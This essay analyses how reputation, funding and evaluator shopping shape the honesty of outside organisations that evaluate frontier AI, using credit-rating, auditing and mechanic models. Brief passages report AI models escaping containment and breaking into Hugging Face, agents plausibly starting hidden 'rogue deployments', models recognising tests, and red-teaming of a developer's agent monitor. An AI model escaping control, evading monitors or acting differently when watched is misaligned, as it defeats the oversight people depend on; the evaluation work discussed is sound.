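# Reputation and trust when several organisations independently evaluate frontier AI systems

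## Who evaluates frontier AI systems and what users can check

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability benchmarks. The companies that build these systems (developers), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test their own models for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Since about 2022, a small number of outside organisations (evaluators) have also tested the models, and some examine the developers' safety practices too. The users of what evaluators publish are customers, insurers, investors, regulators and members of the public.

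Users can check very little of an evaluation themselves. A hospital choosing a model might read that an outside evaluator found the model's risks acceptably low. The hospital does not have the test questions, which evaluators often keep private so that they do not leak into training data. It cannot inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the developer's internal records, and the version on sale may differ from the one in the report. The hospital therefore has to judge the report mostly by what it knows about the evaluator.

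Outside evaluation became prominent in autumn 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, and after researchers left Anthropic warning of existential danger. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive then promised to place evaluators inside the company, that OpenAI's chief executive endorsed the idea, and that a voluntary White House accord encouraged developers to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

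### Evaluation, audit, certification and endorsement

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. An audit is more demanding, because a qualified party works systematically through an organisation's records, technology and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. In certification, the certifier also declares that the system or company meets criteria set in advance. An endorsement expresses approval and need not rest on any test.

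An invented case shows how much evaluation, auditing, certification and endorsement can differ. A developer claims that its model refuses requests for help with dangerous pathogens. An evaluator sends the model 500 such requests and reports that it complied with six, a rate of 1.2%. Strictly, this evaluation covers only those 500 requests as worded. An auditor would also ask whether customers get the tested version, and whether the developer had left out the result of an earlier, similar test. Given the same evidence, a certifier with a 1% limit would refuse the certificate and one with a 2% limit would grant it. A well-known biologist could publicly and sincerely praise the developer for taking the danger seriously, whatever the rate was.

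An honest evaluation can be informative and still fall well short of a guarantee, and evaluators have been wary of certifying anything. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) judged the science too young for outside tests to give confident assurance that a system is safe. The people interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in autumn 2026 were not much more confident. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results hold outside the specific settings of a test. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which makes this harder. Still, Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks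 in the service of some long-term goal.

Even the modest word "evaluation" covers jobs of very different value to a user. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment:

- In confirmation, the evaluator re-runs or reviews the developer's own tests. This can catch a scoring error, but re-running a test will not reveal a danger that the test never covered.
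- In robustness work, the evaluator brings methods of its own choosing and so has a chance of finding what the developer missed.
- In supplementation, the evaluator lends the developer specialist knowledge or extra hands, for example to design a biology test. This may improve the developer's testing a good deal, but it is not a check on the developer's claims.

The effort put into testing also varies. UK AISI described tiers of testing that ranged from automated question sets, which take a few days, to full expert red-teaming, in which specialists spend several weeks trying to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. The statement "external experts tested the model" in a developer's report could refer to any of this testing.

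METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian non-profit that studies how far AI systems can act on their own. As a project of the Alignment Research Center, it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before release and worked with Anthropic on Claude, and some people came to regard it as an auditor. METR later clarified that it had audited neither model and had not meant to claim any meaningful oversight. It described the work as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve", or as research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and was neither entitled nor required to tell anyone outside the developers what it found. Nobody had formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release. Its access was also too limited for a proper evaluation. In the GPT-4 case, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and they never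 had the final version, which OpenAI had improved in ways relevant to the abilities being tested.

OpenAI had disclosed the limits on access in its own report on GPT-4, so readers could be confused without anyone making a false statement. They saw a competent outside evaluator named beside a model and assumed the evaluation covered more than it did. Financial auditing has had the same problem, known as the "expectations gap", for decades. The public believes that an audit rules out fraud, but the auditor's mandate is narrower. In AI, the gap can benefit a developer, because the evaluator's reputation lends weight to conclusions that the evaluator was never in a position to reach.

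METR's role has since grown. Brundage and colleagues count its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first real frontier AI audits, at the lowest of the four levels of assurance they propose. In March 2026, according to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. So a user who hears only that METR looked at a model cannot tell whether the work resembled the GPT-4 pilot or the Frontier Risk Report.

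### Kinds of evaluator

Non-profits do much of the work on catastrophic risk. Besides METR, they include Apollo Research, best known for testing whether models deceive their users; SecureBio, which measures what models can do in biology; and Transluce, a research group whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. Most of them depend on donations and on developers' willingness to give them access. METR takes no money from AI companies but acknowledges using a significant amount of free model access.

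Governments have their own testers, chiefly UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). State bodies can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hostile actors that no charity has. Brundage and colleagues credit the two institutes with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. Secrecy also limits what the public learns, because governments often cannot publish the details of how a model could help in an attack.

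The commercial firms do different kinds of work. Vals AI builds benchmarks of professional work, such as that of lawyers, bankers and doctors, and companies use its scores to choose between models. Irregular specialises in security and in 2025 published an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is sending staff to work inside Anthropic, which is covering the cost.

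Public leaderboards are probably the most familiar evaluators. Arena, also known as LMArena, shows visitors answers from two unnamed models and ranks the models by the visitors' votes. Artificial Analysis combines scores from many benchmarks into an index. These rankings mostly measure the quality of a model's output, and a high rank is no evidence that the model is safe. Leaderboards also attract investors, who valued LMArena at $1.7 billion in January 2026, three years after two Berkeley researchers founded it, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

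Users can check some of these groups' findings more easily than others, and the most important findings tend to be the hardest to check. Anyone can put the same question to two public models and see whether Arena's ranking looks plausible. Vals AI scores models on private test sets, which protects the scores from developers who might train on the questions but also prevents readers from rerunning the tests. METR's conclusions about internal models are based on systems that outsiders cannot use.

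Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, so a well-equipped sceptic could in principle repeat much of their work. Testing with this level of access also reveals the least about what happens inside a developer. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the important barrier for harm, and some evaluators want outside tests to begin while a model is still in training. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations have so far not reached developers' live internal systems. If evaluators do gain access to those systems, their findings will be better, but users will be less able to check them.

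### The size of the field

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examined 75 public system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. It mapped every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning that the developer had tested its own model. Roughly 166 came from outside organisations, an average of a little over two per card.

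Outside evaluators are also less varied than a long list of names would suggest. The same ones evaluate systems from several developers, and some receive money from developers whose systems they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be if allocated by chance.

The method captures only what evaluators and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues observed that system cards sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, so the true share of outside work may be higher than the cards suggest. Undisclosed money might make the funding base broader than it looks, or more dependent on developers. The 68% is a share of a count, so it describes what developers cite and doesn't measure how deep each test went. Even with these limits, a typical system card is mostly a developer's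 account of its own product.

Some evaluators are growing fast from a small base. METR had 20 employees in March 2024, when Time's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* profiled it, and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. The two sums are not directly comparable, since donors may pay a commitment over several years. Vals AI grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026. In *Series A*, its chief executive, Krishnan (2026), announced $40 million of new investment at a valuation of $400 million. Krishnan also reported that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all cited the company's results.

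The developers employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Realistic tests are also expensive. One tester told Axios that his team would have to buy unpublished software flaws to responsibly test whether a model can exploit them, and that each can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

### Why a safety evaluation is a credence good

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a chair before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. The buyer of a credence good cannot judge its quality even after using it. After a car repair, for example, the driver knows that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. A finding that a frontier system is acceptably safe is an unusually strong example of a credence good, because the failures that would expose a bad finding are rare, often come late and are hard to trace to a cause.

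When serious failures are rare, users need a long clean record to judge whether an evaluator is careful. Suppose that a careful evaluator clears only systems with a 1% chance of serious failure in a year, while a careless one clears systems with a 3% chance. A user who doesn't know which kind an evaluator is starts with 50% confidence that it is careful. One of its cleared systems then runs for a year without a serious failure. That outcome had a probability of 0.99 if the evaluator is careful and 0.97 if it is careless, so the user's confidence should rise to 0.99/(0.99 + 0.97), or about 50.5%. Ten such system-years would raise it to 55%. Reaching 95% would take about 145, even if failures are independent and the user hears of every one. These numbers are invented, but similar ones would lead to the same conclusion.

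A failure is more informative. In the same example, a single failure should cut the user's confidence from 50% to 25%, provided the user can tell that the evaluator should have foreseen it. This is usually unclear, because the developer may have changed the model after the test, or a customer may have connected it to tools that the evaluator never saw. Brundage and colleagues warn that an initially accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Delayed harm is even harder to trace to an evaluator's mistake, because the developer may have replaced the model several times by then. Good warnings are also hard to recognise, because if the developer removes the danger, no accident follows and outsiders can't tell the warning from a false alarm.

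Some findings are easier to check than others. A bank that picks a model because of its Vals AI score will learn within months whether the model does the work, so it can judge the score by experience, as a diner judges a restaurant meal. Claims about dangerous abilities are only partly checkable. If an evaluator reports that a model cannot write working attack software and members of the public then get it to do so, the report was clearly wrong, but an evaluator who overstates the ability may never be corrected. Investigations after an incident also help. Two METR employees and a contractor prepared a post-mortem of the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. But most readers cannot check the post-mortem either, and have to decide how far to trust the people who wrote it.

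The conditions under which an evaluator worked are easier to judge, if it discloses them. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum operating conditions that includes questions about access and conflicts of interest. In its disclosure on OpenAI's Astra model, which NPR reported, SecureBio said it received four of the five business days of testing that OpenAI had agreed to. Under the standard, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment accordingly. A reader who knows no biology can still consider those figures.

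## When reputation keeps an evaluator honest

An evaluator's reputation is what others believe, from its past conduct, about how accurate and honest its next report will be. Users who cannot check a finding have to rely on that reputation. The usual argument that they can do so safely is that an evaluator would not risk issuing a lenient report (one more favourable to the developer than its evidence supports), because it would be ruined if the truth came out.

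Credit rating agencies, which grade the risk that borrowers will not repay, argued for years that concern for their reputations kept them honest. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) quotes a former executive vice-president of Moody's, one of the three big agencies, as saying "what's driving us is primarily the issue of preserving our track record". The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis nevertheless called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". The argument from reputation can therefore fail badly, so it helps to examine its parts separately.

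### The premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

- Users learn that a report was lenient.
- They then stop relying on the evaluator.
- Losing their reliance costs the evaluator money or influence.
- The loss is larger than whatever the evaluator gained from the lenient report.

Of these conditions, the most doubtful for safety findings is that users learn of bad reports, since serious failures are rare and hard to trace. Users also have to blame the right evaluators. If accidents ruin careful evaluators almost as often as careless ones, being careful does little to protect an evaluator. And users need to know whose report they are reading. Klein and Leffler (1981) point out in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that when buyers cannot tell which firm made a product, a bad product hurts every firm in the industry and its maker bears only part of the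 loss. The same problem arises when a system card credits unnamed "external testers".

Users who learn of a bad report may still have to keep using the evaluator. American regulators had written credit ratings into the rules for banks since the 1930s, and the international Basel II rules let banks use approved agencies' ratings to calculate how much capital they needed. A bank that had lost faith in a rating could still need it to comply with the rules. Three years after the crisis, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was still questioning whether the agencies had good reason to provide unbiased information.

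Whether an evaluator suffers when users stop relying on its reports depends on where its income comes from. A developer that pays for a public report does so partly because users will believe it, so the fee should fall if they stop believing it. A developer that wants private help with debugging doesn't care whether users trust the evaluator. A loss of trust would hurt a non-profit such as METR through its donors and its influence on developers and governments.

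### Comparing the loss with the gain

The last premise is about sizes, which a small calculation can compare. Let V be the present value of an evaluator's expected future income. One developer supplies a share s of V and will leave after a harsh report. If the evaluator writes a lenient report, the developer stays, but with probability p the leniency is discovered and the evaluator goes out of business.

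An honest evaluator keeps (1 − s)V and a lenient one can expect (1 − p)V, so an evaluator does at least as well by being honest only if p is at least as large as s.

Suppose p is 0.3 and V is $10 million. An evaluator that gets 80% of its income from the developer keeps $2 million if it is honest and can expect $7 million if it is lenient. If the developer supplies only 10%, the evaluator keeps $9 million if it is honest and can still expect $7 million if it is lenient.

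V appears on both sides and cancels out, so a famous evaluator whose future is worth $100 million faces the same choice as an obscure one with the same s (the share that depends on one developer) and p (the chance of exposure). In this case, having more to lose does not make the famous evaluator more honest, although people often say it does. A bigger reputation helps only if it lowers s or raises p.

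The calculation so far overstates how well reputation keeps an evaluator honest, because it assumes that exposure comes immediately and leaves the evaluator with nothing. The table keeps p at 0.3 and shows how large a share of the evaluator's income one developer can supply before leniency pays better. The discount rate measures the evaluator's impatience. At 10%, the evaluator values $1.10 next year the same as $1 now.

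| What exposure does | Largest share at which honesty still pays |
|---|---|
| Ends the business at once | 30% |
| Ends it after five years, discount rate 10% | 19% |
| Costs half the business at once | 15% |
| Costs half the business after five years, discount rate 10% | 9% |
| Ends it after five years, discount rate 30% | 8% |

In the last two rows, even the evaluator with a 10% client does better by being lenient. A five-year delay is plausible for a safety finding, and a young company that must raise money again within 18 months may well be impatient.

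Mistaken blame further weakens the incentive to be honest. Suppose an honest evaluator has a 25% chance of ruin because users wrongly hold it responsible for an accident. With the 10% client and immediate exposure, honesty is then worth 0.9 × 0.75, or 67.5% of V, while leniency is still worth 70%.

In practice s will often be larger than one client's fees. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so for an evaluator with five equal clients and no other income, s is 20% if one client leaves. If a harsh report about that client scares off another, s is 40%. But the developer may not leave. If the chance that it leaves is only 50%, honesty pays whenever p is at least half of s. That chance depends on whether the developer can find a more lenient evaluator. The developer can also punish an evaluator without cutting its fees, by withdrawing access.

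The reputation argument assumes that the evaluator is selfish, as Klein and Leffler do when they assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. Many people who test AI systems for catastrophic dangers presumably do value it, but trusting them for that reason is separate from the reputation argument.

### Profits, and reputations that firms spend

Klein and Leffler asked what would keep a seller honest if there were no courts. They assumed very favourable conditions, in which every customer knows as soon as a firm cheats one of them and never buys from it again. Even then, a firm will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of good work, because an honest firm earns nothing extra by staying in business and so loses nothing when its customers leave. Customers who understand this refuse to pay for high quality, and nobody supplies it.

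Customers can keep a firm honest by paying it more than its costs. The firm stays honest if the profits it expects from future customers are worth more today than the one-off gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler describe the extra payment as a kind of protection money for honest work.

Imagine-based figures show how the time customers take to discover cheating affects the profit an evaluator needs. A hypothetical evaluator sells one evaluation a year. A thorough one costs it $1 million and a superficial one that looks the same to the customer costs $600,000, so cheating saves $400,000. At an interest rate of 10%, a profit of $40,000 a year for ever is also worth $400,000, so a fee of $1.04 million is just enough to keep the evaluator honest if customers discover cheating within the year. If discovery takes five years, the evaluator can keep the saving five times before anyone leaves, and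 the necessary profit rises to about $244,000 a year. Klein and Leffler make the general point that the premium over cost has to be higher when customers share information poorly, forget, or are continually replaced by newcomers who know nothing of the past.

High profits attract new firms, and Klein and Leffler expected these firms to compete by spending money on things that lose their value if the firm is caught cheating, such as a brand name or an expensive sign. This spending works like collateral. Their mechanism fails if everyone knows the date of a firm's last sale. The firm has no future sales to lose by cheating on that one, so customers will not pay extra for it. Without that premium to protect, the firm has no reason to be honest on the sale before it either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. An uncertain end date does less damage, so an evaluator known to be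 closing when its grant runs out is a worse risk than one that might close some day.

In Klein and Leffler's account, a premium keeps a firm honest because the customers it might cheat would stop buying from it. Moody's had such a premium and, according to Demos, a think tank that argued for reforming the rating agencies, quadrupled its profits between 2000 and 2007. For five of those years it had the highest profit margins of any company in the S&P 500. But the premium did not keep the agencies honest, because they were paid by the issuers of the securities, who wanted high grades.

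*Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models that situation formally. In the model, reputation disciplines an agency only when a large enough fraction of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products, which is close to the condition that s must be small. When complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it is certain to inflate ratings.

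So an agency may build a reputation in order to profit later from false grades. One explanation is that issuers will pay little for a top grade from an agency investors distrust, so the agency gives up little by being strict. As investors come to trust its grades, issuers will pay more for a false one. A long clean record would then be weaker evidence that the next report is honest than it seems, at least when the next client is a big one.

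As support, Mathis and colleagues report that the proportion of subprime mortgage securities rated AAA, the highest grade, rose over the eight years before their study, other things being equal. The trend fits the theory, but honest overconfidence among the agencies during a housing boom could produce a similar one.

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2009) is more hopeful about firms with good names. In its model, a firm's quality depends on its past investment. The incentive to invest grows with reputation if customers learn mainly from bad news, because a respected firm has more to lose, but shrinks with reputation if they learn mainly from good news. Users of safety evaluations learn mostly from bad news, so a respected evaluator should have good reason to keep its methods up to date. This result is compatible with that of Mathis and colleagues, whose model includes clients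 who want to buy the good name and misuse it. A respected evaluator may have strong reasons to be competent and still be tempted to slant its conclusions for a large client.

The value of a reputation also changes with the business cycle. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro tie it to fee income, how often the rated securities default, and competition for analysts. In a boom, fees are high and few defaults occur to expose poor ratings. AI evaluation is in a similar boom now, with investors and donors putting in money much faster than users can test the findings. Evaluators' behaviour today, good or bad, may therefore not be a reliable guide to their behaviour when money is short.

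### Two audiences

Moody's had to think about its reputation with issuers, who wanted an agency that was easy to deal with, as well as with investors, who wanted accuracy. Bouvard and Levy also quote Mark Froeba, a former senior vice-president at Moody's, who described a deliberate strategy of replacing a culture of getting ratings right with one that was supposed to be "business-friendly". An AI evaluator is in a similar position if users value candour and developers value leniency or discretion.

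Car inspections provide good evidence that clients reward leniency. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of California's vehicle emission tests, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage where their car had passed than to one where it had failed. Demand also responded to a garage's failure rate across all its customers. The garages cared about their reputation with drivers, who chose the garage and wanted to pass, rather than with the people who breathe the exhaust.

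*(Good and Bad) Reputation for a Servant of Two Masters* (Bar-Isaac and Deb, 2013) models a servant whose two audiences have opposed wishes. In each round the servant performs two tasks, and on each it can please one audience, please the other, or choose a compromise that both value somewhat. Servants differ in which audience they naturally favour, and acting against that preference takes effort. The audiences pay according to what they expect to get.

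The effect of reputation depends on which tasks each audience sees. If each audience sees only one of the tasks, the servant is tempted to give each what it wants on the task it can see. Both audiences foresee this and pay less, so the extra effort is wasted. If both audiences see every task, the servant cannot act one way for one audience and another way for the other, and compromise can become worthwhile.

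With one set of numbers that fits the conditions, a servant earns 2 per round by following their own leaning,[^] 1.5 by pleasing each audience separately, and 2.4 by compromising openly.

An audience rewards the servant with 2 when both tasks go its way, 1 when only one does, and 0.8 for each compromise. The servant loses 0.5 in effort when going against their own leaning and 0.4 when compromising. A servant who pleases each audience separately therefore receives 1 from each and loses 0.5, while one who compromises openly on both tasks receives 1.6 from each and loses 0.8.

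Users see an evaluator's published report, while the developer also sees the meetings, the drafts and the arguments over wording. An evaluator that criticises a developer in print but reassures it in private is doing what Bar-Isaac and Deb warn about, and users who suspect this will discount its reports even when they are accurate. One of Bar-Isaac and Deb's remedies is an open compromise, which might be a published rule that gives the developer two weeks to correct factual errors and requires the evaluator to list every resulting change. Their other remedy is to give up one audience and its money. METR has partly done this by refusing payment from developers, but it still needs their cooperation.

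The assumption that the parties want opposite things is too strong for AI. A developer loses heavily if an evaluator misses a danger that later causes a disaster, so it has its own reasons to want an accurate evaluation, particularly when the results are private.

Bouvard and Levy show that a certifier may prefer a middling reputation even if nobody pays it extra for a favourable result. Imagine 100 sellers, of whom 40 have a good product, worth $100,000 to buyers, and 60 have a worthless one. Certification costs $20,000, whatever the outcome. Good products always pass, and their owners would rather keep them than clear less than $30,000. The certifier's income then depends on how many of the bad products it catches:

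| Bad products caught | What happens | Fees collected |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | A certified product is worth only about $43,000, so good sellers stay away and the certificate becomes worthless | 0 |
| 50% | A certified product is worth about $57,000, so good sellers apply, and bad sellers gamble on an even chance of passing | 100 |
| 90% | A bad seller's one-in-ten chance is not worth the fee, so only good sellers apply | 40 |

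In Bouvard and Levy's model, a certifier earns most when it correctly identifies half of the bad products. If people consider it too inaccurate, it works harder, and if its reputation for accuracy is too good, it lets its standards slip to attract weaker sellers. The journal version, *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets*, claims only that profit can follow this pattern. Frontier developers are also too few, and their systems too mixed, to sort into good and bad sellers. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that a flat fee paid in advance removes the temptation to be lenient, because the evaluator may want the next developer to expect an easy evaluation.

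### When looking honest distorts the report

The danger so far has been too much leniency, but an evaluator that badly wants to look honest can also be too harsh. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) uses the example of a car mechanic to describe a market in which the wish to look good destroys all the benefit of trade.

Suppose half of all cars need a new engine, half need a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. An honest mechanic wants to do the right repair, but customers know that some mechanics are crooks who replace every engine. Customers can see which repairs a mechanic has done but not whether the cars needed them.

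Suppose customers start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a mechanic is a crook. A crook always replaces the engine and an honest mechanic does so half the time, so each replacement raises their suspicion, to 18% after one, 31% after two, 47% after three and 64% after four. If a correct repair is worth 1 to the customer and a wrong one is worth −3, customers will stay away once their suspicion passes 50%.

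Suppose customers think there is a 47% chance that an honest mechanic is a crook, and she gets a car that really needs a new engine. If she replaces the engine, she loses her future customers. If she does a useless tune-up, she proves that she is not a crook, since crooks never do tune-ups. A mechanic who cares enough about the future does the tune-up. Customers can work this out, so they already stay away at 47%. Replacing the third engine would therefore lose her future customers, just as replacing the fourth would have, and the same reasoning applies at 31%, at 18% and finally at 10%. Nobody hires the mechanic, although she is honest and wants to do the right repair.

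If users suspect that an evaluator clears every AI system, their suspicion grows a little each time an honest evaluator clears one. The evaluator can prove them wrong by raising an alarm, and after several favourable reports in a row it may be tempted to do so on thin evidence. Users then learn to ignore its alarms. If users instead mainly fear alarmist evaluators, an honest one might hold back a justified warning to seem level-headed. Wolitzky (2024) calls this kind of misdirected effort "pandering" in *Reputation in Markets*, lecture slides for a course at MIT.

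Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, showed that the problem arises only when customers are free to stay away and every action that would make them want to come carries some risk of looking bad. Letting customers learn how earlier repairs turned out does not help if that information is even slightly imperfect. The problem goes away if customers can see exactly what the expert did, or if they think it likely enough that the expert always does the right thing. Ely and Välimäki add that the loss is avoidable when all the parties have long-term aims, as a regulator or a large insurer that deals with the same evaluator for years might.

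The practical remedy is for evaluators to publish enough of the evidence behind an alarm or a clean result for other experts to check whether the conclusion follows. Where secrecy prevents this, both a run of favourable reports and a sudden harsh one are ambiguous.

### Arthur Andersen

The case of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen challenges both the view that reputation keeps evaluators honest and the view that reputation doesn't matter. Andersen was one of the five largest auditors in the world, with about 85,000 staff. It audited Enron, an American energy company that hid debts, overstated its profits and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

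Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than the audit. That was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. If exposure meant losing all of that revenue, then by a simple calculation a 1% chance of exposure should have been enough to keep Andersen honest.

A firm's employees can have different things at stake from the firm itself. Enron was the main client of the Andersen partner in charge of its audit. If 90% of his own prospects depended on keeping Enron, he would have been better off being lenient unless exposure was at least 90% likely. A few people in the Houston office could risk the whole firm's reputation. Andersen had internal specialists who were supposed to prevent this, but when one of them objected to some of Enron's accounting and Enron complained, the firm took him off Enron matters.

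Andersen may also have thought it could survive exposure because it had done so before. In June 2001 it paid $7 million to settle SEC charges over its audits of Waste Management, and it stayed in business. After the Enron scandal, clients began to leave. Prosecutors charged the firm in March 2002 with obstructing justice by destroying documents, and a jury convicted it in June. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

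It is hard to say how much of Andersen's collapse was due to its loss of reputation. The criminal charge frightened away clients who might otherwise have stayed, and a convicted firm could not go on auditing listed companies. But a favourable opinion from Andersen had clearly lost much of its value to clients before the verdict. The rating agencies survived mistakes that did far more economic damage. An evaluator trying to guess how much exposure would harm it therefore has precedents ranging from very little harm to the collapse of the firm.

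An AI evaluator can have Andersen's problem even if it is much smaller than Andersen was. One AI developer's fees are presumably trivial to Accenture, which owns Faculty, but the Faculty team going into Anthropic may work mostly for that client. A user of the evaluation would want to know who in the evaluator's company can overrule the team, and whether that person's pay or promotion depends on the same client.

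### Experts with their names on the line

If the trouble at Andersen was that individuals could risk a shared reputation, an obvious answer is to put their own reputations at stake. Forum AI, which evaluates how AI systems handle politics and breaking news, claims to do this. According to its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI*, the company uses no anonymous raters, and its experts have spent decades building public reputations. It argues that this makes them materially harder to quietly capture or pressure: "Their names are on the line, which means their independence is self-reinforcing."

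A former policymaker or well-known journalist probably gets most of their income and standing elsewhere, so little of either depends on any one AI developer. Andersen's partner in Houston had no such outside income or standing.

The low chance of exposure is a bigger difficulty. Forum AI argues that experts are necessary because the hardest questions are matters of judgement, on which information is incomplete and reasonable people disagree. For the same reason, it is very hard to prove that an expert was too lenient towards an AI system's answer about a disputed military strike. Forum AI names its panel but does not say in its account whether outsiders can see which expert gave which score. If they cannot, each expert is almost as well hidden as an anonymous rater.

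Fame can also make reputation a weaker check on an evaluator. An eminent historian's reputation rests on her books, so a lenient score for a chatbot would hardly damage it. Suppose she gets 2% of her income from the panel and would lose that by being strict. If she is lenient, she has a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost her 5% of her future income. The expected cost of leniency is then 0.5%, a quarter of the cost of honesty. Exposure would have to be at least 40% likely for reputation alone to keep her honest. She may well be honest anyway because of her character and comfortable position, since few eminent people would bother to shade a score for 2% of their income.

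Public experts also have an image to protect, so they face the same problem as the mechanic. A commentator known for left-wing views might mark down a fair answer that happens to favour the left, in order to look impartial. Forum AI looks for people who can set their views aside, and it mixes policymakers, journalists and academics so that each can catch distortions the others miss. But it offers no comparison of named and anonymous experts, so its claim about independence is plausible but untested. Publishing each expert's scores and reasons next to the answers they judged would make the claim much stronger, because rivals and colleagues could hold a bad judgement against the person who made it.

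## Choosing the evaluator and publishing only the good results

A developer can mislead users even if every evaluator reports exactly what it found, because the developer often decides who tests its system and which results become public. Lenient reporting is the evaluator's act, whereas in evaluator shopping the developer seeks several assessments, or chooses among evaluators, to obtain a favourable result. In selective disclosure, the developer publishes some results and withholds others, so that the published ones mislead.

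Shopping and selective disclosure usually go together, but either can happen alone. A developer that hires the one evaluator whose methods rarely find problems is shopping, even if it publishes the full report. Selective disclosure can happen with a single evaluator, for example when a developer has it test for ten dangers and publishes only the eight reassuring results.

### Five honest evaluators

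Suppose five honest evaluators test an unsafe system. Each has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that all five fail it is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the developer has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass. If it may choose which results to publish, it can publish one pass and withhold the rest. With ten evaluators, the chance of getting at least one pass is 89%. If the developer orders the five evaluations one at a time and stops at the first pass, it will pay for 3.4 on average.

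The right conclusion to draw from a pass depends on what users know about the other tests. Suppose half of all systems are unsafe and each evaluator passes a safe system 90% of the time.

| What users know | Chance that the system is unsafe |
|---|---|
| It passed the only evaluation that took place | 18% |
| The developer had five results and picked a pass to publish | 40% |
| It passed one evaluation out of five | 99.9% |
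| It passed four evaluations out of five | 2% |

A user who doesn't know about the other four evaluations will put the risk at 18%, less than half the true figure of 40%. Learning that there were five corrects the estimate but doesn't recover the lost information. The five evaluations lowered the user's estimate only from 50% to 40%, whereas a single one with no selection would have lowered it to 18%.

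If the developer has to publish all five results, the extra evaluations help users. Suppose the evaluators and their error rates are the same as before, and users trust a system only when at least three of the five evaluators pass it. An unsafe system then gets through 6% of the time, and a safe one 99% of the time.

Shopping works here because honest evaluators disagree. If all five used the same tests and made the same mistakes, the developer would gain nothing by asking more than one, and the unsafe system would pass 20% of the time.

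### Complexity and credulous users

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings shopping and asset complexity*, used this dependence on disagreement to explain inflated credit ratings before the financial crisis. They pointed out that payment alone could not explain why an upward bias had appeared only recently, because issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s. They proposed that the assets had become more complex.

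Every agency in their model is honest, and its ratings are right on average. The issuer can look at several ratings and disclose only the most favourable before it auctions the asset. Agencies give similar ratings to a simple asset, so a second rating is hardly worth buying. Ratings differ more for complex assets, and once an asset is complex enough, the issuer gains by shopping for the best one. Published ratings then rise even though the agencies are as honest as before.

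A similar threshold appears if an AI system deserves a safety score of 60 out of 100 and honest evaluators' scores scatter around 60 in a bell curve. In a simple case, where the standard deviation (the typical error) is 1 point, the better of two scores averages 60.6. In a complex case, where it is 10 points, the better of two averages 65.6 and the best of five averages 71.6. A developer that will pay for a second evaluation only if it adds at least 2 points on average will shop for a better score in the complex case but not in the simple one. Safety evaluations of frontier systems are probably close to the complex case, since evaluators use different prompts and tools and spend different amounts of time trying to make a model misbehave.

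Skreta and Veldkamp also assume that investors are naive, meaning that they take the disclosed ratings at face value and do not ask what the issuer left out. How much evaluator shopping harms AI users depends heavily on whether those users are equally naive.

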